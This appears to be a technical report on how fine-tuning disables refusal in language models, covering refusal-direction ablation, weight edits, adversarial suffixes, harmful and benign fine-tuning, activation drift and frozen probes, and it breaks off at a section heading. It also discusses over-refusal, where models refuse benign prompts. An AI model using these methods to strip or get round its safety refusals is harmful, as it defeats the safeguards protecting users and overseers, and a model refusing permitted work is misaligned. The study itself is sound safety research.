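# Upstream activation drift and unchanged refusal circuitry in fine-tuned language models

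## Refusal directions, the residual stream and fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing scam. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a new and usually small set of examples, can remove this behaviour. In some puzzling cases, the model stops refusing even though fine-tuning has left the parameters that carry out refusal unchanged.

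The same computation can produce a different output when its input changes, so any account of these cases has to start with the input to each part of a language model.

### What a layer reads and writes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which process these vectors in a stack of layers. Llama-3 8B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 32. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned starting vector, and each layer adds to it twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps as

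$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. The attention block, Attn, brings in information from positions 1 to $i$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The equations leave out some details, such as layer normalization, which rescales vectors. The model converts the vector from the last layer into a probability for every possible next token.

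Both steps are additions, so substituting the equations into one another gives the input of any layer as a sum:

$$x_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i) + \sum_{k=1}^{l-1}\Big[\mathrm{Attn}^{(k)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(k)}\big) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

The input to layer 12 is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 11 have added. If fine-tuning changes only the weights of layer 3, that layer adds a different vector. Layer 4 then receives a different input, so it also adds a different vector, though its weights are unchanged. The same happens in each later layer, and attention carries the change to later token positions.

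Layers earlier in the forward pass than a given layer are upstream of it, and later layers are downstream. On a fixed prompt, changing weights affects only activations downstream of the change. In this report, a reader is any fixed computation that takes the residual stream as its input, such as an attention head, an MLP neuron or a classifier that a researcher has attached from outside.

### The refusal direction

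A model's refusal circuitry consists of the components that turn signs of a harmful request into a refusal. No one has fully mapped this circuitry in a large model, but researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that largely controls refusal.

To find it, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded activations at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, where the model has the whole request behind it and is about to answer. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $i$, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on harmful ones:

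$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This is the difference-in-means method, and it yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate whose removal lowered refusal most on a separate set of harmful prompts, provided that adding it induced refusal on harmless prompts and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on them. They rejected candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because removing a direction so close to the output might only block the words that begin refusals. The chosen layer was 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, so how much of the network lies upstream of the refusal direction depends on the model.

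They then intervened in two ways. Directional ablation removes the component of every activation along the direction,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one and $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ extends along it. They did this at all layers and all positions. Activation addition sets $x' = x + r$, at all positions but only at the layer from which $r$ came.

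The study covered 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction largely stopped the refusals. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, the share of answers that contained a refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

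Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along $\hat{r}$. The edit barely affected general ability. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 79.9 to 79.8. But refusal fell less uniformly than the main result suggests. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the prompts in HarmBench, another test set, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions.

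Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, repeated the experiment on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions; and Meta's finished Instruct model. They tested each version on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, using the refusal direction extracted from that version.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal of harmful prompts, before and after ablation | Refusal of harmless prompts, before and after addition |
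|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.59 |
| SFT | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 1.0 |
| Instruct | 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.0 → 1.0 |

The Instruct row matches the earlier result almost exactly, but the SFT row does not. Adding the direction to the SFT model made it refuse everything, while removing the direction did not stop most refusals. So in some models, a single difference-in-means vector can cause refusal without being necessary for it.

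Later work has therefore replaced the single direction with a cone of directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for cones in which every vector controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all sums $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N$, where the $b$'s are mutually perpendicular vectors and the coefficients are non-negative and not all zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although more of the sampled vectors had weak effects as the dimension grew. Ablating one direction also weakened the expression of a perpendicular one in later layers. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning on refusal along only one vector can thus miss a change along the others.

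#### Where the direction comes from

Base models do not refuse harmful requests by default, but Arditi and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction already exists after pre-training and that safety training connects it to refusal. They took the direction from a chat model and measured how strongly the corresponding base model's activations aligned with it. In all four pairs they examined, alignment was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat model. They also warn that "refusal direction" is only a functional label, since the direction might equally represent "harm" or "danger".

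Du and colleagues qualify this conclusion with the reverse experiment, in which they extracted a direction from the base model and applied it to the Instruct model. Ablating the direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts only from 0.98 to 0.95, and adding it raised refusal of harmless prompts only from 0 to 0.08. The two results are compatible because harmful prompts can push a base model's activations along the chat model's direction even though the base model's own difference in means points mostly in another direction. A refusal direction is always an estimate from one particular model. Estimating it again after fine-tuning gives a new vector, and the distance between the old and new vectors is a different quantity from how far the activations themselves moved.

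#### Refusal lost with every weight intact

An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply with a harmful request when a user appends it. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat with 128 harmful instructions. With the suffix, the last token's alignment with the refusal direction dropped to roughly the level of harmless instructions. Random suffixes of the same length had no such effect. The eight attention heads that normally write most strongly along the refusal direction wrote far less along it, because their attention had moved from the instruction to the suffix.

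The model's weights had not changed, so the heads ran the same computation on different inputs, and the model stopped refusing. This shows that refusal circuitry can be fully intact and still fail to produce a refusal. But the result comes from one suffix in one small model, and the prompt caused the failure, so we cannot infer from it what fine-tuning does.

### Probes, fine-tuning methods and refusal scores

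Ablation and addition show what a direction does when somebody manipulates it. A linear probe answers a more modest question, namely whether some piece of information is present in the activations in a simple form. The researcher collects activations $h$ with labels, such as harmful and harmless, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for one label and near 0 for the other, where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe then assigns a label according to whether $p$ lies above a threshold, usually one half. A difference in means can itself serve as $w$. Du and colleagues built probes for truthfulness in this way, from the mean activations on true and on false statements. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, probes that they fitted on five sets of statements classified a sixth set with an accuracy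 of 82 to 99%, depending on which set they held out. Such a result shows that a linear rule can recover the label. Whether any component of the model relies on the same information is a separate matter, which only an intervention can settle.

Fine-tuning itself comes in two common forms. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model so as to make the training answers more probable. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

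$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{k}BA$$

$B$ is a tall, thin matrix with $k$ columns, $A$ is a short, wide one with $k$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $k$ of 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA never changes the stored $W$, but a layer with an adapter computes with $W'$, so only layers without an adapter keep their old computation.

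#### How researchers score refusal

The simplest way to score refusals is to search the answers for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 12 strings, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", anywhere in the text. Du and colleagues count such phrases only at the beginning. A second language model can instead judge whether the answer is harmful; Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, is often used. Most recent studies use a judge of this sort to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer.

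Phrase matching and judging measure different things, and they can disagree in either direction. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited model in the Arditi study politely explained that the Earth is round, an answer with no refusal phrase and no harm. Another answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a harmless mixture of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. In the opposite case, a model began by saying it could not provide scripts for illegal activities, then outlined the steps for breaking into a secure facility.

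Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, compared phrase matching with Llama Guard on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts and found 9,653 disagreements, or about 11%. In 92% of these, the answer matched no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Because a low refusal score can overstate the harm a fine-tune has done, they never infer one score from the other. They also require a refusal to be coherent, because a broken model may produce refusal phrases amid nonsense. To test this, they check that the original model does not assign the text too low a probability.

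### Refusal after fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning aligned models on a few harmful examples removes their refusals, and that even benign training data weakens them. Arditi and colleagues reproduced the harmful case by training a LoRA adapter for Llama-3 8B Instruct on 243 harmful instructions with compliant answers, which took about ten minutes on one GPU. Refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.00, and the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe fell from 0.97 to 0.08. In 2026, Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples reduced refusal in six openly available models from at least 0.91 to at most 0.06.

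In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models from 2024 on 100 benign examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. A judge model then scored their responses to a set of harmful prompts. Full fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B Instruct.

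These results call for caution, particularly for Llama, whose MMLU score dropped from 68.6 to 55.0 in the same run, so the fine-tuning damaged more than refusal. Qwen lost less than five points. LoRA on the same 100 examples left the attack success rates at 2.4 and 4.5%, although with 5,000 examples the rate for Llama rose to 44.8%. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection comes from the low rank itself.

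All these studies measured the damage from the models' outputs. The refusal rate would be near zero whether fine-tuning had rewritten the refusal circuitry or had left it alone and altered the activations that reach it.

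## How changes in early layers can stop an unchanged refusal circuit from working

We can separate damage to the refusal circuitry from damage to its input by splitting the model at some layer. If $f$ is the part below the split and $g$ is the part above it, the original model computes $g(f(x))$ on a prompt $x$. Here $f(x)$ is the residual stream at every token position, because attention heads above the split also read earlier positions. Fine-tuning turns $f$ into $f'$ and $g$ into $g'$. For simplicity, we treat the output as a single score that is high when the model is about to refuse.

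### Input change and reader change

Adding and subtracting $g(f')$ splits the total change in the score into two terms:

$$g'(f') - g(f) = \underbrace{\big[g(f') - g(f)\big]}_{\text{input change}} + \underbrace{\big[g'(f') - g(f')\big]}_{\text{reader change}}$$

The input change is the effect of feeding the new activations to the original upper layers. The reader change is the further effect of replacing those layers with the fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning leaves every weight above the cut unchanged, then $g' = g$, the reader change is exactly zero, and any loss of refusal must come from the input change. If it instead leaves every weight below the cut unchanged, the input change is zero.

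Whether a weight change counts as a change to the later layers or to their input depends on where the model is divided. A changed weight in layer 10 is part of the later layers if the division is at layer 5, but it affects their input if the division is at layer 15. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) illustrates this with an attention module whose projection matrix is $W$. Fine-tuning adds a matrix $\tilde{W}$, so the module's output on an input $x$ changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + \tilde{W}x$. The paper calls the extra term $\tilde{W}x$ harmful embedding drift. The drift comes from a weight change in this module, but every later layer receives it as a change in input. Any claim that activation drift caused a failure therefore has to specify the layer at which the model is divided.

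The split also depends on the order in which one swaps the parts. Replacing the upper layers first gives

$$g'(f') - g(f) = \big[g'(f) - g(f)\big] + \big[g'(f') - g'(f)\big],$$

where the input change is now the second bracket. The two versions of the input change differ by

$$I = g'(f') - g'(f) - g(f') + g(f).$$

The interaction between the two changes is zero only if the new activations have the same effect on the old upper layers as on the new ones.

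Interactions are hard to avoid when the outcome is a yes-or-no matter such as refusal. Suppose that a model refuses when its score is above 0, that the drifted activations lower the score by 3, and that the new upper layers also lower it by 3:

| | Original activations | Drifted activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original upper layers | 4 (refuses) | 1 (refuses) |
| Fine-tuned upper layers | 1 (refuses) | −2 (complies) |

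The scores are additive, so their interaction is zero. But if we count refusals while swapping the activations and the upper layers one after the other, whichever we swap second looks entirely responsible, even though the model complies only because both changed.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, derive the same decomposition for a single layer that computes $y = \phi(Wh)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. Near the original weights $W_0$ and activation $h_0$,

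$$\Delta y \approx \phi'(W_0h_0) \odot \big(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0 + \Delta W\,\Delta h\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They drop the interaction $\Delta W\,\Delta h$ as a second-order quantity and treat the other two terms as independent sources of safety loss. That is reasonable when both changes are small. When the activation moves by as much as its own length, though, the dropped term can be as large as $\Delta W\,h_0$.

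Their argument against methods that only restrict the weights is that the first term, $W_0\,\Delta h$, remains even if $\Delta W$ is zero. They add that the preserved weights will amplify the shift, citing the inequality $\|\Delta y\| \le \|\phi'\|_\infty \|W_0\| \|\Delta h\|$. But the inequality gives only an upper bound, and a large shift can also pass through $W_0$ with almost no effect, depending on its direction.

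### Three changes that defeat a fixed linear reader

The role of direction is easiest to see in a linear reader, which computes $s = w \cdot h + b$. If $w$ and $b$ stay fixed, the constant cancels and

$$\Delta s = w \cdot \Delta h = \|w\|\,\|\Delta h\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the drift and $w$. Only the part of the drift that lies along $w$ matters. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given $w$. If $w$ has length 1, a random drift of length 64 therefore changes the score by about 1, while a drift of length 4 directly against $w$ lowers it by 4. The overall size of activation drift is a poor guide to its effect on refusal.

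The following three examples are invented and use one linear reader to represent the whole refusal circuitry. The reader's scores average 3 for harmful prompts and −3 for benign ones, and are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses when the score is above 0. Before fine-tuning, it fails to refuse 0.1% of harmful prompts and wrongly refuses 0.1% of benign ones.

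#### Uniform shift

Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation and that this lowers every score by 4. The mean for harmful prompts falls to −1, and the reader now misses 84% of them. The mean for benign prompts falls to −7, so the gap between the groups is still 6. Because the ranking of prompts is unchanged, AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt outscores a random benign one, does not change either. Lowering the threshold to −4 would fully restore the reader's original accuracy.

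When an activation drifts steadily, the refusal rate can hold for a while and then drop quickly. A shift of −1 raises the share of missed harmful prompts to only 2.3%, but −2 raises it to 16% and −3 to 50%. In real fine-tuned models, Lee and colleagues found that an old threshold failed while the ranking stayed largely intact.

Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning can add a nearly constant vector to a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking, with their originals. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding a scaled version of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled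 its training data. Removing the average made the model worse on the training data and better on unrelated text.

The offset is an average, so it could vary a lot between prompts, and the study did not test whether it points against the refusal direction. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the offset, so the offset may be much weaker after fine-tuning on broader data.

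#### Rotation

Now suppose the vector from the benign mean to the harmful mean keeps its length of 6 but rotates around its midpoint, 80 degrees away from $w$. The fixed reader measures only the part that still lies along $w$, which is $6\cos 80^\circ \approx 1.04$. Along $w$, the harmful mean is now at about 0.52 and the benign mean at about −0.52, so the reader misses 30% of harmful prompts and refuses 30% of benign ones.

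If the spread is 1 in every direction, a probe fitted to the new activations would separate harmful from benign prompts as well as before. Adjusting the threshold would not fix the old refusal circuit, however. To miss only 0.1% of harmful prompts again, the circuit would need a threshold of about −2.5, and the model would then refuse 97% of benign prompts.

In this example, the mean harmful activation moves by 3.9 units, almost the same distance as in the uniform shift. Re-estimating the refusal direction after fine-tuning would show an 80-degree rotation here but no rotation under the uniform shift. A stable refusal direction therefore does not prove that activations have stayed in place.

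#### Normalization

In most transformers, attention and MLP blocks read the residual stream after a normalization step that divides the vector by its size. Suppose fine-tuning adds a component that is perpendicular to both $w$ and the original activation, and $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as that activation. By Pythagoras, the activation is now twice as long. Its component along $w$ has not changed, but after normalization the refusal circuit receives only half as much of it as before.

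The effect depends on the constant $b$. If $b$ is zero, halving a score cannot change its sign, so the reader makes the same decisions. Now suppose that $b = -3$ and that the normalized component along $w$ averages 6 on harmful prompts and 0 on benign ones, which gives the same starting scores as in the other examples. Halving reduces the harmful component to an average of 3, so the average score on harmful prompts falls to 0 and the reader misses half of them. Measuring drift along $w$ in the raw residual stream would not detect this change.

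| Change | Harmful prompts missed | Benign prompts refused | AUROC of the old reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | above 0.999 |
| Uniform shift of −4 | 84% | almost none | above 0.999 |
| Rotation by 80 degrees | 30% | 30% | 0.77 |
| Doubled norm, with $b = -3$ | 50% | almost none | above 0.999 |

Fine-tuning can also leave refusal intact but make it easier to break. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes harmful activations moving away from the refusal region from a change in the region's shape, for example when harmful activations cluster near its edge. In the linear example, if harmful scores shrink to a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the reader still misses only 0.1% of harmful prompts. A further shift of −1.5 would make it miss 50%, whereas the same shift applied to the original distribution would make it miss 7%.

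Real refusal circuitry is nonlinear. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum, and an attention head compares pairs of positions, so drift can also change which tokens the head attends to. Any smooth component still responds approximately linearly to a small drift, with its gradient at the original activation acting as the weight vector. This approximation can fail badly when the drift is large, and checking whether it does requires running the model.

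### How far an activation has to move

The units in these examples are arbitrary. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how far activations in a real model had to move before it stopped refusing. They were studying over-refusal, the refusal of benign prompts that look harmful, such as one asking how to kill someone in a mobile game. They computed the difference $R$ between the mean activations for 64 harmful and 64 benign prompts at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-chat. For each over-refused prompt, they subtracted $\gamma R$ from the activation $a$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 until the model gave an answer that GPT-4o judged compliant. A $\gamma$ of 1 moves the activation by the full distance between the two means.

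The required shift differed from prompt to prompt. It correlated at 0.63 with the length of the activation's projection onto $R$, so prompts further along the refusal direction generally had to move further. Dabas and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the network refuses whenever $R \cdot a$ exceeds a threshold $d$. The smallest sufficient shift is then

$$\gamma^* = \frac{R \cdot a - d}{\|R\|^2}.$$

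If the projection onto $R$ alone determined the required shift, the points would lie on a straight line, apart from rounding to steps of 0.1. The correlation is 0.63, so the projection accounts for about 40% of the variance. Some of the rest may be noise from rounding and from the judge. The unchanged layers may also respond to a direction $w$ that differs from $R$. The required shift would then be $(w \cdot a + b)/(w \cdot R)$, which the projection onto $R$ would predict only roughly.

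Dabas and colleagues also report a flat boundary that perfectly separates refused from answered prompts. This is weak support for the linear model, because in 4,096 dimensions such a boundary exists for almost any labelling of up to about 4,000 points. They present the model as an aid to intuition.

The measurement does not directly give the distance harmful prompts have to move. Over-refused prompts lie between the benign and harmful clusters, so harmful prompts probably have to move further than over-refused ones.

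The same study then made the shifts permanent by training a single layer. The training objective was to move the activations of benign and over-refused prompts away from the refusal direction and those of harmful prompts further along it. In Llama-2-7b-chat, training only layer 13 raised the average compliance rate on five over-refusal test sets from 61.5% to 90.7%, while the refusal rate on harmful prompts from the AdvBench test set stayed at about 99%. The layers after layer 13 were frozen, so changing that one layer's output was enough to stop many of the refusals they had previously produced.

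The result shows that the mechanism is possible, but the researchers deliberately trained the activations to move this way, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. The effect was much smaller in Gemma 7B, where compliance rose from 71.8% to 77.0%. Training layer 5 or layer 25 of Llama-2-7b-chat instead left compliance at about 61%. The depth of these layers may explain this, but so may the training strength, because the method works only within a narrow range of strengths and the best strength for one layer may not suit another.

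A variant designed to produce the same shift on every prompt made the model output nonsense, so a large uniform shift in a real network may damage much more than refusal.

### Why benign fine-tuning does not correct the drift

Guo and colleagues write the objective of ordinary fine-tuning as

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If the dataset $D$ is benign, it contains no harmful prompts and no refusals. The activations of harmful prompts do not appear in the loss at all, so nothing penalizes their movement. In the uniform-shift example, benign scores fall from −3 to −7 and the model goes on answering benign prompts. A developer who watches only the training loss or the accuracy on the new task would see no sign of trouble.

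The missing penalty explains why drift can persist, but it does not explain why activations would drift against the refusal direction in the first place. A small calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that the model answers a prompt with probability $\sigma(-s)$ and refuses otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in a linear probe. When a training example contains an answer, its loss is $-\log\sigma(-s)$, and

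$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sigma(s)\,w.$$

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it pushes the activation directly against $w$. The push is $-0.95\,w$ for a harmful prompt with a score of 3 and $-0.05\,w$ for a benign prompt with a score of −3, which is about 20 times weaker but in the same direction. Because all prompts pass through the same weights, training on benign examples can also move the activations of harmful prompts. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, so even a weak push can add up if it is consistent.

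Drift after benign fine-tuning is in this sense a side effect. Training on harmful data directly favors the drift, because moving a harmful prompt's activation against $w$ makes the compliant training answer more probable. *RefusalGuard* treats movement along the cone of refusal directions as a sign that the task directly interferes with safety. By the calculation above, some of this movement can also be a side effect, so the movement alone is not enough to identify its cause.

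In the same example, the gradient for the refusal circuitry's weights is $\partial L/\partial w = \sigma(s)\,h$, so harmful training data drives changes to the circuitry as well as to its input. Nothing in the loss favours changing the lower layers over the upper ones. How much of the damage arises in each has to be measured, and it may differ between models and training methods.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on a movie-review classification task with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. They measured drift as the length of the difference between the model's attention outputs before and after this fine-tuning, using the same safety-training examples. Drift and the harmfulness of the model's answers both increased with the share of harmful data, while accuracy on the classification task barely changed.

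The researchers identify this drift as the cause of the lost alignment, but the two could increase together because the harmful data causes both. The length of the drift also doesn't show whether it lies along a direction that later components use.

Their runs without harmful data did not effectively break alignment on any of the three tasks they tried, but Guo and colleagues found that refusal collapsed after full fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples. Random examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most or least with safety. Side-effect drift therefore does not seem to require unusual training examples, but it does depend on the task and the training method. In Guo and colleagues' study, a few safety examples restored refusal, which fits the idea that benign training fails to correct the damage because its loss contains no harmful prompts.

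### Three meanings of "unchanged"

Researchers may mean different things when they write that fine-tuning left the refusal circuitry unchanged.

In the strictest sense of "unchanged", the circuitry is frozen, meaning that training could not alter the weights above the cut. Then $g' = g$ for every input, so both the reader change and the interaction are zero, but the activations can still change.

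Even a small change in the weights can change behaviour substantially, because $|\Delta w \cdot h|$ can be as large as $\|\Delta w\|\,\|h\|$. If $w$ has length 1 and the activation has length 50, a change in $w$ of length 0.08 can lower the score by 4, as much as the uniform shift did. Showing that the upper layers hardly moved is therefore not enough without also measuring how that small change affects refusal.

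The circuitry can also be unchanged in function, meaning that it still works on its old input however much its weights have changed. In symbols, $g'(f(x)) \approx g(f(x))$ on harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues found this in fine-tuned models with changed upper layers. The models refused again when those layers received the original model's hidden state. Lee and colleagues note that this does not rule out an interaction between the changed upper layers and the damaged lower-layer states.

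In the earlier table of four scores, the fine-tuned upper layers refuse on the original activations, yet drift alone does not make the original upper layers comply. Refusal on the original activations therefore does not show that drift is sufficient by itself. Showing that requires testing $g(f')$, the original upper layers on the drifted activations. Researchers can run both combinations by patching, which replaces one model's hidden state with another's on the same tokens.

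### Parameter updates that turn towards safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a different explanation of why benign fine-tuning breaks refusal, based on how parameters move during training rather than how activations on a prompt drift. They start by asking why benign fine-tuning affects safety at all, since safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in parameter space, and a random update to a model with billions of parameters should almost entirely miss them. With 8 billion parameters and 1,000 sensitive directions, for instance, only about one part in eight million of a random update's squared length would fall along those directions.

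To identify the sensitive directions, they use the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, the loss of a skill such as refusal is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The leading eigenvectors of $F$ are the directions in which a step of given length does the most damage. Let $P$ be the projection onto them and $g_\theta$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Springer and colleagues then state three conditions for what they call alignment instability:

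1. A few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in $F$.
2. The first update nearly misses these directions, so $\|P g_\theta\| \le \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later updates towards them, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g_\theta\,g_\theta\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how such bending works. Suppose refusal depends only on $b$, with a safety loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, and the fine-tuning loss is $L = -a - cab$. Training starts at $a = b = 0$, where the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step changes only $a$. But as $a$ grows, increasing $b$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training changes $b$ too. Early in training, $a \approx t$ and $b \approx ct^2/2$. The safety loss is then about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about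 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Early in training, the movement along sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

The damage grows with the square of this movement, so it grows with the fourth power of training time. They infer that keeping only the initial update away from sensitive directions gives temporary protection.

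The theorem is narrower than the paper's claim that degradation is inevitable. The bound becomes positive only after $t$ exceeds about $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, and it holds only while the cubic term remains small. The main proof also assumes that the original model is optimal for every safety skill, although the paper says that weaker local conditions suffice. The most important limitation is that the result depends on $\gamma$, which the paper does not measure because doing so takes too much compute for large models.

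Their experiments support parts of the account. In the models they examined, $F$ did have a few dominant directions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed an Overlap Score, which estimates how far the total weight change lies along sensitive directions. A judge model rated the harmfulness of the answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

Full fine-tuning of Llama on each of three benign datasets raised its harmfulness from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77. Training on bad medical advice raised it to 3.65, and training on openly harmful data raised it to 4.51. The Overlap Score was generally higher for the datasets that raised harmfulness more. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples, chosen by a method for finding damaging examples in benign data, which raised harmfulness to 3.70 although its Overlap Score did not clearly stand out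 from those of the benign sets.

With LoRA, the Overlap Score did not clearly track harmfulness. On two of the benign datasets, Llama's harmfulness after LoRA was 1.10, slightly below its starting value, so benign fine-tuning does not always cause measurable damage. The theory differs from simpler explanations in holding that updates begin perpendicular to the sensitive directions and turn towards them later. The Overlap Score cannot show whether this happens because it uses only the total weight change.

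Activation drift and curved updates are compatible in principle. By the chain rule, the effect of a lower-layer weight $\theta_f$ on the refusal score is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta_f} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_f}.$$

A lower-layer weight is thus safety-critical if changing it moves the activation $h$ in a direction that affects the refusal circuit in the upper layers. Fine-tuning updates could shift towards changing such weights, causing activation drift that stops the circuit from working even though its own weights are unchanged. If the sensitive weights lie mostly in the upper layers, the same theory predicts that the circuit itself changes instead. Guo and colleagues, who also use Fisher information, argue that the damage occurs in the last layers.

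The accounts differ about the start of training. A constant offset that builds up from the first step would lower refusal scores roughly in proportion to training time, while updates that start perpendicular to the sensitive directions would barely change the scores at first. A sudden collapse in the refusal rate is consistent with both, because a threshold can turn a steady decline in scores into an abrupt change in behaviour. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to track the scores on harmful prompts over the first few updates, before any refusals disappear.

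## Old probes applied to fine-tuned models

A linear probe fit on the original model provides a simple test for input change. Fine-tuning cannot alter the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, because they lie outside the model. If researchers run the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and apply the old probe to its activations, only input change can alter the scores. A probe reused this way is called a frozen probe.

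A new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model can adapt to the drift, as in the earlier rotation example, so it cannot show what a fixed reader would receive. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97 to 98% of the requests in a malicious-code test set. They fitted separate probes before and after this training, and in the late layers the new probes still separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC above 0.97. Tian and colleagues point out that this shows the information is still there in linear form but does not prove that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

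### Ranking and threshold after harmful fine-tuning

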